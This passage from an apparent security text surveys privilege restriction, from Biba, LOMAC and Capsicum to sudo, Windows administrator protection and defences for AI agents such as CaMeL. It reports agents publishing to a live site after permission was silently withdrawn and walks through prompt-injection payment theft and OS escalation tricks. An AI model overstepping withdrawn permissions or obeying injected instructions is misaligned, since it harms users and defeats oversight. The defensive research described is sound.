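| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some of the requests. Without notice, the agents could have discovered some of the changes by rereading the records, but not a withdrawn approval. Notices clearly help, at least with the stronger models, but they cannot replace the service's check, because a user may withdraw an approval after the agent has read its last message.

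A refusal does not have to end the task. In another experiment, agents fixed bugs and then published their code, but the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live version. When nothing checked the approval, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to the live version in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed its tests, so a benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would have counted these runs as successes. With commit-time authorization, none of the 12 runs changed the live version. In 11 of them, the agent instead published to a test site, which its instructions named as the alternative and which it had separate approval to use.

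The extra checking in CommitGate, the program that Santos-Grueiro wrote to select a complete approval, added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler program that applied the same policy.

Like PORTICO, commit-time authorization depends on correctly written rules. The service checks only the facts listed in its policy, and it cannot stop an action that reaches its target by another route. It also accepts the user's approval without verifying whether the user was deceived, so a payment the user approved because of a false email can pass all five parts of the check.

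## Restrictions that cannot be undone

PORTICO can restore access after a trusted event, such as a person's approval. On some operating systems, a process can lose privileges while it runs, but nothing can restore them. A permanent change of user ID removes the privileges of one identity in this way, and other mechanisms remove access to whole classes of files or system calls. In some of these, the system removes access when the process reads something risky, while in others the program gives up access itself before it reads anything.

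### The low-water-mark rule

In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation proposed several rules for protecting important data from sabotage. Li, Mao and Chen (2007), in *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems*, count five of them, including the low-water-mark rule. Every file and every running program has an integrity level, which indicates how far others can rely on it. When program s reads file o, the system updates the program's level:

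new level of s = min(current level of s, level of o)

The program can write to a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.

Suppose there are two levels, 2 for high and 1 for low. A program at level 2 that reads a level 1 file drops to min(2, 1) = 1 and can no longer write to level 2 files. Reading a level 2 file afterwards does not raise its level, because min(1, 2) is still 1. The program's level is always the lowest of its starting level and the levels of everything it has read. Biba proved that under this rule information from a low file can't reach a high one, even through a chain of programs, because each program that reads low information drops to the low level before it can write that information anywhere.

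The drawback is that a program reading many sources will probably end up at the low level. Suppose an assistant starts at the high level and reads ten documents, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being untrusted. It stays at the high level only if all ten are trusted, which has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each document instead has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being untrusted, the probability of staying at the high level is about 90% after ten documents and 37% after a hundred. Biba acknowledged that a program could sabotage its own work by reading something that made it lose access to files it needed, and that the only recovery was to restart it.

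In practice reads are not independent, because most programs keep reading the same kinds of files. *SLIM main patch* (Hall, 2006) describes SLIM, IBM's proposal to add the rule to Linux with three levels. Hall's system settled into a roughly equal mix of the three levels instead of sinking to the lowest. The web browser Firefox and the mail program Evolution dropped to the lowest level immediately, as they should. Shells tended to drop over time, and Hall answered that users could open new ones. An AI agent that handles many different requests in one session is more like a shell than a browser.

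### LOMAC

The rule had reached Linux six years earlier in LOMAC, a module that administrators could load into a standard kernel. *LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a version with two levels. System programs, libraries and settings are high, while users' files, downloads and network connections are low. A file's level never changes, and a process's level can only fall. A low process can't change high files or send signals to high processes, even if it runs as root.

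LOMAC assigns levels to processes without a list of risky programs. A new process starts at the level of the process that created it, and the first process is high. When a user logs in, the user's shell reads settings files from the home directory. Those files are low, so LOMAC demotes the shell, and everything the user starts from it is low too. Root's home directory is high, so root's shell stays high. A web server falls to the low level when it first receives data from the network. LOMAC cannot detect whether an attacker has hijacked a process that has read low data, so it restricts all such processes.

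Fraser (2000) explains in the mailing-list message *LWM* that LOMAC's design put compatibility first and quality of protection second. Other models are better at limiting each program to the privileges it needs, but they require more configuration. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on a colleague's workstation and forgot to tell him. The colleague, an expert user, did not notice for eleven days, though he used the machine only lightly. Compiling the Linux kernel took 3.1% longer with LOMAC running.

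### Losing access in the middle of a job

LOMAC may demote a process that is partway through writing to a high-integrity file. Ordinary Unix would let the process keep writing because the file is already open. LOMAC instead compares the integrity levels of the process and the file at every write, so the next write after a demotion fails.

Fraser often saw the effect in early versions with the command "ps auxw | less". The ps program sends a list of the running processes through a pipe to less, which displays it a page at a time.

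1. The user runs the command from a high shell, so ps, less and the pipe between them are all high.
2. To make its list, ps reads some low system information, and LOMAC demotes it.
3. ps tries to write the list to the pipe. The pipe is still high, so LOMAC refuses.
4. less has nothing to display.

Fraser solved this by treating all the processes in one such job as a single subject. When `ps` is demoted, `less` is demoted with it, so the list still reaches `less`. This demotes more processes at that point than the original rule would. The solution worked for commands typed into a shell but caused trouble with some scheduled jobs, so Fraser began experimenting with pipes that had their own levels.

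Memory-mapped files left a gap that was harder to close. Once a process has mapped a file into its memory, it can change the file without making any more system calls, so LOMAC cannot check the change. SLIM's developers tried to revoke write access to open files and memory mappings when they demoted a process. A mailing-list reply by Serge Hallyn (2006) quotes the kernel developer Alan Cox's objection that a write may already have passed its permission check and be waiting to finish, which is the problem Redell had described. Cox thought Linux needed a proper system call for revoking access. Hallyn replied that such a call would cut off everyone using the file, but SLIM needed to cut off only one process.

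According to Zohar (2007) in *Re: mprotect abuse in slim*, when SLIM could not safely revoke access, it refused the risky read, so the process kept its level and its open files but did not get the data. Zohar admitted that this might annoy users but said it had happened in only a few cases during testing.

According to a message from a SLIM supporter (2006), the developers of SELinux, another Linux access control system, opposed levels that change while a process runs, because such changes require revocation. FreeBSD did adopt a version of LOMAC. Its manual page, *mac lomac.4*, lists settings that control whether a demotion also revokes shared memory mappings.

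### Programs that restrict themselves

A program under the low-water-mark rule can lose privileges at a bad time. Hall found that the print server CUPS and IBM's Notes handled demotion badly because it came well into startup. SLIM started both at the lowest level so that they could not be demoted later. Capsicum, pledge and no_new_privs instead let a program choose when the restriction takes effect.

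*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for FreeBSD in which a program calls cap_enter() to enter "capability mode". From then on, it can't use any system-wide name, such as a file path, a process number or a network address. It can use only the file descriptors it already holds or later receives. The program can also limit what each descriptor allows, such as to reading only. A descriptor for a directory gives access to the files below it. For example, a process with a descriptor for /lib can open libc.so.7 there, but it can't use "../etc/passwd" to reach a file outside the directory.

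OpenBSD's pledge() restricts a program to a list of the kinds of operation it will still need. *PLEDGE(2)* lists about three dozen groups of operations. The kernel kills most processes that try something outside their list. A program can call pledge() again to shorten the list but never to lengthen it. For example, it might keep permission to open files while it reads its settings, then give that up before it accepts network data.

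The Linux flag no_new_privs stops a process from gaining new privileges by starting another program, but doesn't remove any it already has. For example, setuid bits on that program have no effect, according to *No New Privileges Flag* in the Linux kernel documentation. This fixes the weakness that Torek saw in permanent ID drops, which last only until the process starts another setuid program.

All three restrictions are irreversible because the kernel stores them in its own record of the process and provides no system call to lift them. After cap_enter(), injected code has no equivalent of seteuid(0) to call. It also cannot escape by starting new processes, because they inherit capability mode. New processes and programs inherit no_new_privs too.

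*A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (Anderson, 2017) points out that in an early version of pledge(), a process's restrictions ended when it started a new program. If the process was allowed to start programs, an attacker could escape the restrictions by doing so. The call now accepts a second list of permissions. *pledge() and unveil() in SerenityOS*, about another operating system that adopted pledge(), explains that this list takes effect when the process runs a new program.

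Capability mode also has an exception, but this one is deliberate. A process outside the sandbox can pass new file descriptors to one inside, much as OpenSSH's monitor passes a terminal to its child. The restricted process has permanently lost the ability to open things by name, but its total authority can still grow through the descriptors it receives. An attacker who can trick the outside process into passing one can therefore still gain authority.

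### Opening everything first

A program that is about to give up the ability to open files has to open the ones it needs beforehand. The network tool tcpdump, which displays the packets that pass through a connection, is almost ideal for this. The code that decodes packets has a long history of security flaws, but it runs only after the program has opened its source of packets. In simplified form:

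```
filter = compile_filter(pattern)
source = open_packet_source(filter)

cap_enter()                     # no call undoes this

while True:
    packet = read(source)
    print(decode(packet))       # the risky step
```

Watson and colleagues added capability mode to tcpdump with two lines of code. An attacker who hijacked the decoder could no longer open the user's files but could still read what the user typed, because the program had inherited access to the keyboard. A few more lines removed that access.

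The change also stopped tcpdump from looking up the names of computers from their numeric addresses. The standard library it uses for this reads a settings file on the first lookup, which came after cap_enter(), so the lookup failed. Nothing in tcpdump's own code showed that the library would need the file. Watson and colleagues solved the problem by sending lookups to a separate background program. Many libraries put off such work until the result is needed, so moving a program's own file-opening code to the start may not be enough.

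The amount of work depended mainly on how the program was already organised:

| Program | Change for Capsicum | Existing structure |
|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | About 10 lines | Opens its source, then loops |
| dhclient, which obtains a network address | 2 lines for capability mode | Already split into privileged and unprivileged processes |
| Chromium, the web browser | About 100 lines | Already displays pages in separate processes |
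| gzip, which compresses files | 409 lines, adding about 16% to the program | One process that both opens and compresses files |

gzip needed a new division of labour. One process opens the files and passes their descriptors to a restricted process, which does the compression. At first the new version seemed faster than the old one. Watson and colleagues then found that they had forgotten to pass on the user's chosen compression level, so the restricted process was using the wrong method. After the fix, the sandbox added 2.4 milliseconds per run.

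Chromium runs on several operating systems, so the code needed to sandbox it can be compared across them. The sandbox took 22,350 lines on Windows, mostly to pass blocked requests to a trusted process that could check them and carry them out. A version using seccomp, a Linux filter for system calls, took 11,301 lines, and one using Capsicum took 100. Capsicum's designers made the comparison, and the 100 lines don't include the earlier work of splitting the browser into processes.

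pledge() is easy to add, but its groups are broad. Anderson gives the example of a program that needs to open one private file for writing. The permission it must keep also lets it write to any other file that the user can change. Choosing the groups takes some work too, since OpenBSD's *pledge* warns that programmers will need to study the interfaces their program calls.

### Nothing to restore, and so nothing to attack

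The argument for one-way restriction is that it removes a decision attackers could exploit. If a privilege can come back, something has to decide when restoring it is safe, and an attacker can try to influence that decision, as the PAM flaw in OpenSSH's monitor allowed. A process cannot leave capability mode, so its own restriction involves no such decision. The restriction holds whether or not anyone detects the attack, and however long the attacker waits. The same reasoning applies to a fence on an agent's tools.

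A permanent restriction lasts only as long as the thing it restricts, and an attacker may be able to influence what replaces it. On BSD systems, a setting called securelevel blocks certain operations even for root. Any root process can raise it, but only the system's first process can lower it. Li and colleagues quote FreeBSD's documentation on the weakness of this arrangement. The computer reads many files during startup before it raises the level, so an attacker who has changed one of them can run code at the next restart before the restriction takes effect. Administrators could protect all those files, but they would then have to take the system down to change a setting.

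### Exemptions

The main argument against one-way restriction is that much necessary work requires both risky input and high privilege. LOMAC's rule stops programs from changing system settings on instructions from the network, but pump, a program that configured a computer's network connection, had to do exactly that. Administrators also need to log in remotely, so sshd must read from the network and then start a high-privilege shell. Fraser therefore exempted some programs from demotion, as did later systems such as UMIP, which Li and colleagues built for Linux.

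| System | Programs that keep their level after certain risky reads |
|---|---|
| LOMAC | pump, syslogd, sshd, lup |
| SLIM, on Hall's computer | yum, login, sshd, dhclient, dbus-daemon, Xorg, postfix |
| UMIP, in a sample policy | sshd, yum, vim, cat |

All three systems exempt sshd, so a flaw like regreSSHion, which let strangers run code in sshd as root, could have defeated any of them. Li and colleagues accept this risk because exempting sshd leaves one program exposed at the high level instead of every network server. SLIM's restrictions were also not entirely one-way, because two programs, passwd and userhelper, could help a less trusted process gain a higher level.

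UMIP exempts vim and cat because people may use them only to look at a file. Without the exemption, displaying an untrusted file would demote the program. An agent can't safely have the same exemption, because the text it reads can change what it does next.

The sample policy also lists 13 programs that fall to the low level but keep particular privileges there. For instance, the file server vsftpd can still read the password file because it has to check logins. If an attacker makes it start a shell, the shell does not get that privilege. Li and colleagues tested UMIP by giving themselves a root shell over the network, as an attacker might. With UMIP on, they could not install either of two rootkits (tools for keeping hidden control of a computer), email the password file to themselves, or alter a user's web pages. The exemptions were therefore narrow enough for UMIP to stop some common attacks,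 but Li and colleagues write that designing them took much of the effort.

Instead of exempting a process, an administrator can raise the level of the data. For example, LOMAC's lup can copy a downloaded software update from the low part of the system to the high part, where high processes can read it without dropping to the low level. UMIP has a similar tool that removes a file's "contaminated" mark. Only a high process can use either tool this way, so a hijacked low process cannot promote its own files. The administrator is supposed to check the file first, but lup only copies it and records the copy.

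## Access that is granted for a task and expires

LOMAC, SLIM and UMIP all let sshd keep its high privilege permanently, although it needs that privilege only at certain moments. The alternative is to keep privilege low and raise it briefly when a task requires it. System administrators have worked this way for decades, and cloud companies now recommend it for AI agents. Each period of high privilege then needs a defined end, such as a time limit, the program's exit or the completion of the task.

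### Sudo and its remembered password

The sudo command lets a user run one command as root. It is a root-owned setuid program that checks a list of what each user may run, prompts for the user's own password and starts the command. Administrators often need several such commands in a row, so after the user enters the right password, sudo runs further commands without asking for it again for a limited time. The default is five minutes, and some Linux distributions set fifteen. The default settings limit this to the terminal session in which the user typed the password, and each use of sudo restarts the time limit.

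Suppose Alice installs an update with sudo at 10:00 and types her password. At 10:02, in the same terminal, she runs a downloaded script without sudo, so it starts with her ordinary privileges. But the script can call sudo itself, and sudo will run the script's command as root without asking for her password again. A coding agent that runs commands in her terminal could do the same.

A hostile script that starts before Alice has typed her password can wait in the background and try sudo once a minute, using an option that makes sudo fail instead of prompting. Once she has typed it, the script can keep the access from expiring by calling sudo every few minutes. The time limit is therefore a poor defence against hostile code that is already running in the terminal. Even without renewing the access, such code needs only one command as root to change sudo's rules so that Alice's account never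 needs a password again.

An administrator can set sudo's timeout to zero so that every command requires a password, but hostile code running as Alice can get around this too. It can edit the settings file that her shell reads at startup so that typing "sudo" runs a fake version, which captures her password or adds a command of its own. This resembles Bishop's PATH attack on setuid programs. A shorter timeout doesn't prevent it, because any of Alice's ordinary programs can change the environment from which she starts privileged commands.

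### Administrator protection in Windows

Windows had a similar weakness. User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, runs most of an administrator's programs with limited privileges and raises them when necessary. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, explains that UAC never became a reliable barrier partly because the limited and elevated programs run under the same account and share its files and settings. A hostile program can therefore change something that an elevated program will later read. To reduce the number of prompts, Windows 7 also let selected Microsoft programs gain administrator privileges without one, and attackers learned to misuse those programs. One public collection lists 81 ways around UAC, some of which no longer work. Microsoft had by then stopped calling UAC a security boundary, so it did not prioritize fixing these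 bypasses.

Its replacement is administrator protection, an optional feature of Windows 11. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026), an elevated program runs under a hidden account that Windows creates for the purpose, and the user must approve each elevation, for example with a fingerprint.

| | UAC with its usual settings | Administrator protection |
|---|---|---|
| Account that elevated programs use | The user's own | A hidden, separate one |
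| Files and settings | Shared with limited programs | Separate |
| Elevation without a prompt | Allowed for selected Microsoft programs | Not allowed |

On Windows, a program's administrator privileges last until it exits, and the next program needs a new approval. This is stricter than sudo's remembered password, but it sets no time limit, so a command window opened as administrator in the morning still has those privileges in the afternoon if nobody closes it.

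Microsoft invited Project Zero to look for flaws before the release, and it found nine ways to gain administrator privileges silently. Microsoft fixed them all. One depended on how Windows finds the C: drive. Each logon session can have its own list of drive letters, which Windows creates when a program in the session first needs it. Windows checks this list before the general one.

1. The attacker's limited program makes Windows start a particular administrator program that needs no prompt.
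2. Before the new program opens a file, the attacker's program causes Windows to create the list for that session. Through a quirk in how Windows assigns ownership, the limited user ends up owning it.
3. The attacker adds an entry that redirects C: to a folder under the attacker's control.
4. The administrator program loads what it takes to be a system library from C:, and so runs the attacker's code.

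Project Zero had known of the quirk for years but had found no practical use for it. Under UAC, all of a user's elevated programs shared one session, and some program had always created the list before an attacker could. Administrator protection starts a new session for each elevation, so the list briefly does not exist, which made the quirk exploitable.

Google Project Zero (2026) traced five of the other flaws to an exemption for accessibility software. A screen reader must be able to read and click windows that belong to administrator programs, including the elevation prompt, so Windows starts such software at a high integrity level without a prompt. In the first version of administrator protection, this software still ran under the limited user's account and relied on that user's settings. The On-Screen Keyboard, for instance, loaded a library from a location the user could change, which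 let an attacker run code at high integrity. The attacker could then start a disk-cleaning task that Windows runs with administrator privileges, and insert code into it as soon as it created a window. Microsoft now runs accessibility software with a restricted version of the hidden account's privileges.

Microsoft introduced the feature in an optional update in October 2025 and switched it off on 1 December because of a compatibility problem with applications. Another bypass became public in June 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42829* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 7.8 out of 10. Microsoft started to roll the feature out again on 27 August. According to its release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), the feature is off by default and "not classified as a formal security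 boundary". That wording is weaker than the goal Microsoft had described to Project Zero, and it leaves some doubt about how quickly Microsoft will fix future bypasses.

Even a version without bugs would depend on the person who answers the prompt. Project Zero expects malware to keep getting administrator privileges by forcing users to accept, and notes that users may not be able to tell from the program named in the prompt what is about to happen. Approval also gives a program full administrator privileges, however small the job. Project Zero would have preferred a system that could grant a user specific additional access for certain tasks.

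### Short-lived tokens for agents

Online services can already grant access in smaller pieces. An agent's software usually identifies itself to such a service with a token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. The token carries certain permissions, and in the simplest arrangement anyone who has it can use them. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends giving agents tokens that cover only the current task and expire after 15 to 60 minutes. For operations that need more, it recommends just-in-time access. A workflow grants the extra permission when the agent needs it, and the system withdraws it when the operation completes or the session expires.

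Expiry works well when credentials are stolen long after they were issued. If an attacker finds a year-old log file, a permanent key in it may still work, but a 30-minute token will not. Expiry helps less if a thief gets the token as soon as the service issues it, because a program can do a lot of damage in half an hour. AWS also suggests accepting requests only from approved networks, so that a stolen token fails when used from elsewhere.

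Expiry also prevents misuse of forgotten permissions. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance for agent builders describes how such permissions accumulate. A team gives an agent a broad role to read data. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write permission, again more broadly than necessary, and nobody narrows it afterward. AWS warns of a similar habit, where developers respond to each access error by adding a permission they never remove. If every grant has an end date, it lapses unless somebody justifies it again.

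Microsoft advises that an agent should keep its identity while its entitlements, meaning active roles, tokens and approvals, expire. The agent starts with a minimal set of permissions, gains more for a particular workflow and automatically loses the extra permissions when the workflow completes. Creating a new identity for every task and deleting it afterwards would remove the privileges just as surely, but an organisation needs a lasting identity to name a person responsible for the agent, review its permissions over months and shut it down quickly. A stable name in the logs also makes it easier for investigators to find out after an incident which agent deleted a file, under which role and on whose behalf.

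Something other than the agent has to detect when the task is complete. PORTICO does this for coding agents with trusted events. A time limit is cruder, but it is also independent of the agent as long as the agent can't renew the grant itself, the way Alice's script could with sudo.

### Asking for more in the middle of a task

An agent often discovers only during a task that it needs another permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has a procedure for this. The standard is widely used. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the protocol, and the client is the software around the model that connects to the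 server.

Suppose the bill-paying assistant uses an accounting company's MCP server over the internet, and the user has so far allowed it only to read invoices.

1. The model calls the server's payment tool, and the client sends the call with its current token.
2. The server refuses, because the token does not cover payments, and returns an error that names the missing permission.
3. The client opens a page where the user can approve that permission.
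4. If the user agrees, the service that issues tokens sends the client a new one that includes payments.
5. The client repeats the call.

The protocol has described this exchange since its November 2025 version. The exchange makes it practical to start an agent with few permissions, because a missing permission no longer ends the task. Only the user, or a policy set by the user's employer, can approve the new token, so the decision is not left to the model.

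The model's tool call starts this process, though, and an injection can cause that call. A hostile email that makes the assistant try to pay a bill leads to the same error and approval page as a genuine request. The page usually lists a type of access, such as making payments, but not the account that will receive the money. The new token then works for any payment until it expires. If the underlying approval never expires, the client may be able to get more tokens without asking the user again.

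Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide on each tool call using a record of who passed authority to whom, from the user down to the tool, and a record of where the content behind the call came from. The token gives the accounting server some of the authority record but none of the content record, so the server cannot determine whether the account number came from the user or from a stranger's email.

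### Working out permissions from the text of a task

The system can avoid some of this trouble by deciding on permissions before the agent has read anything. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a way to do this automatically. Companies usually give employees permissions by role because changing them for every task would take too much time. But an agent receives its task as text, so a program can use that text to predict which permissions the task needs.

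In Noyan's design, an agent gets a permission only if three checks allow it. The first is a fixed limit for the agent's department. The second is a classifier, a model that reads the task and gives each permission a confidence score. Riskier permissions need a higher score. The third is a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests in the same task.

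The test data came from Noyan's earlier work, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, which presented 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with the fewest permissions it requires out of 15. For the evaluation, Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Anthropic's much larger Claude Haiku 4.5, which got six examples and no further training.

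To measure the reduction in risk, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3. An agent with all 15 permissions has a total weight of 31. Department limits alone removed 27.9% of that on average, and adding the classifier raised the figure to 84.4%. The measure counts every permission withheld, including those that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The error rates are therefore just as important:

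| Result on 100 tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks given at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |
| Average weight of unnecessary permissions per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

An unnecessary permission gives an attacker something to use, while a missing one makes the task fail or makes the agent ask the user for another approval. At RoBERTa-large's rate, an agent with 40 tasks a day would lack a permission it needed about eight times. Users who see eight requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, will probably learn to approve them without much thought.

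Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a necessary permission, and precision (roughly the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) should be at least 0.90. No setting met both. The strictest setting for RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.94 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. The most permissive setting for Haiku lowered that share to 10%, but its precision was about 0.70.

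Noyan doubts that a better classifier would help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. Permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants at the setting Noyan recommends. That permission covers both harmless and highly sensitive data, so the classifier cannot allow access to one without the other. Replacing the classifier's decision on external email with a fixed list improved precision and reduced the share of tasks that lacked a permission they needed from 21% to 18%.

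The rules against combinations made no difference while the classifier was working. Without the classifier, they reduced the weight of three departments' permissions by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 of 90 tasks lost web access because the agent also had permission to read uploaded files, even though none of those tasks needed to read one. Noyan suggests applying the rules while the agent works, so that it loses web access only after it has read a file. That would be very close to a fence, but Noyan has not tested it.

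All 600 tasks were legitimate, so these figures don't measure how the classifier performs under attack. The classifier runs before the agent opens any email, so an injection in an email can't affect what access it grants. But Noyan expects it to grant too much if an attacker can influence the task description itself, which could easily happen when an agent takes its tasks from customers' support requests.

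### How much exposure this removes

A small calculation shows what per-task access can and cannot do. Suppose an agent does 40 tasks a day, and two of them require payments. If it always has payment access, an injection in any of the 40 tasks could try to send money. If the system turns payments on only for the two tasks that need them, and every task has its own session, the number of exposed tasks falls from 40 to 2:

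(40 − 2) / 40 = 95%

The risk falls by the same 95% only if injections are equally likely in every task. If one task in a hundred contains an injection, an agent with permanent access to the payment tool encounters an injection while it has that access 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 times a day, or once every two and a half days. With access granted for each task, this happens 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a day, or once every fifty days.

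Mistakes in granting access reduce the benefit a little. If the system wrongly turns payments on for 5% of the other 38 tasks, about 1.9 more tasks are exposed each day, and the reduction in exposed tasks is about 90%.

Sharing a session between tasks does more harm. Suppose all 40 tasks run in one session and the second payment is the last task of the day. An injection like the one in Monday's newsletter can then enter during any earlier task and remain in the session until that payment, so all 40 tasks are exposed again.

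The assumption about where injections arrive is the weakest part of the calculation, because an attacker who wants money has good reason to put the injection in a bill. The remaining risk equals the share of injections that arrive in payment tasks, which is 2/40, or 5%, if attackers spread them evenly, but 50% if half of them are in bills. If the injection is always in a bill, limiting payment access to the two payment tasks gives no protection, because the agent has to read the bill and pay in the same task.

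## Splitting an agent into a privileged and a quarantined model

The bill-paying assistant uses the same model to read the bill and to make the payment. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes giving these jobs to different models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

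### How the two models work together

Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes messages between the models. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email.

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
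4. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends it to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
5. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that this step is complete.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user, and the controller fills in the text.

An instruction in the email may take over the quarantined model, but that model cannot call any tools, and the privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model sorts an email into a fixed category, such as "invoice" or "newsletter". The controller can then check that the answer is one of the allowed categories and pass it to the privileged model.

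Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The summary can also deceive the user. For example, it might include an instruction to paste a block of encoded text into a website to see a funny picture, when the block contains private data.

### How far the likeness to OpenSSH goes

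The design resembles OpenSSH's split into a monitor and a child.

| | OpenSSH before login | Two-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a stranger's data | The child | The quarantined model |
| Holds the authority | The monitor | The controller, acting for the privileged model |
| Starts each step | The child, by sending a request | The privileged model |
| What the restricted side sends back | Requests that the monitor checks against a table | Text that the privileged model handles only by name |

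The quarantined model is more restricted than OpenSSH's child process. A hijacked child can send requests in an unexpected order, which is how the PAM flaws arose, but the quarantined model can only answer the question it receives.

But the agent has to rely on that answer far more than OpenSSH's monitor relies on the child. The monitor checks the password itself, so a hijacked child gains nothing by reporting that the password was correct. When an agent pays a bill, the quarantined model supplies the account number, and the controller may have nothing to check it against. If the number is the attacker's, the privileged model sends the controller a request to pay VAR2, as the user requested, and the attacker gets the money. In Dongol's formal model of the two-model design, an injection can only corrupt an answer, which is still enough to steal a payment.

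### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to address it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model, or planner, writes its whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The program is in a restricted form of Python, because language models write Python well. A plan for the bill might look like this:

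```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Harlow Paper")

bill = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the amount and the account number", email, output=Bill)

send_money(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The second step limits the quarantined model's answer to a record with an amount and an account number. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) says the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. A value inherits the labels of everything used to compute it, so the interpreter still treats the account number as coming from the email after the quarantined model has extracted it. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they do not give their holder authority over anything.

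Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call after checking it and the labels on its arguments. For example, the payment policy might accept an account number that the user typed or that is on the user's list of suppliers, and require the user's approval for any other.

| What the email contains | What happens |
|---|---|
| A genuine bill with the supplier's usual account | The account is on the list, so the payment goes through |
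| A hidden instruction to send the bank balance to a web address | Nothing, because the quarantined model has no tools and the plan fetches no web pages |
| The attacker's account number | The interpreter stops before the payment and asks the user |
| The right account but an inflated amount | The payment goes through, because this policy does not check amounts |

The labels listing who may read a value protect secrets. For example, a policy could block a plan from emailing the user's bank balance to the supplier because the balance's label does not list the supplier as a reader.

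Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter rule, which forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. Under that rule the assistant could never pay a bill from an email, because the amount has to come from the email. A compromise is for the plan to take the account number from the user's saved suppliers and only the amount from the email. The attacker can then change only the amount, which the policy can limit.

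CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before it runs. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, much like Chen and colleagues' model of setuid(), and searches all the machine's paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes that path to the planner, which revises the plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as whether an account number is on a list, can still be checked only when the program runs.

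### Results on AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies off and then on, to separate the effect of the two-model split from that of the policies. In 97 of the 144 pairs of user task and attacker goal they examined, the attack needed a step that no plan for the user's task would contain, so the split alone should usually stop it. In the other 47, the plan could contain everything the attacker needed.

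With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with another, and a few attacks succeeded. With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any run that finished, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks with both models. There were only 16 tasks, so these percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested CaMeL with a search attack like the one Nasr and colleagues used, but the attack ran for only six rounds and its only feedback was how often each version succeeded. The table covers AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel worlds. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack.

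| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were in the travel world, where AgentDojo's scoring can be misleading. In a test of another defence, described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent booked the hotel the user wanted and then quoted its reviews. One review was an injection that recommended a different hotel, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. Some of the successful attacks on CaMeL may have been counted for the same reason.

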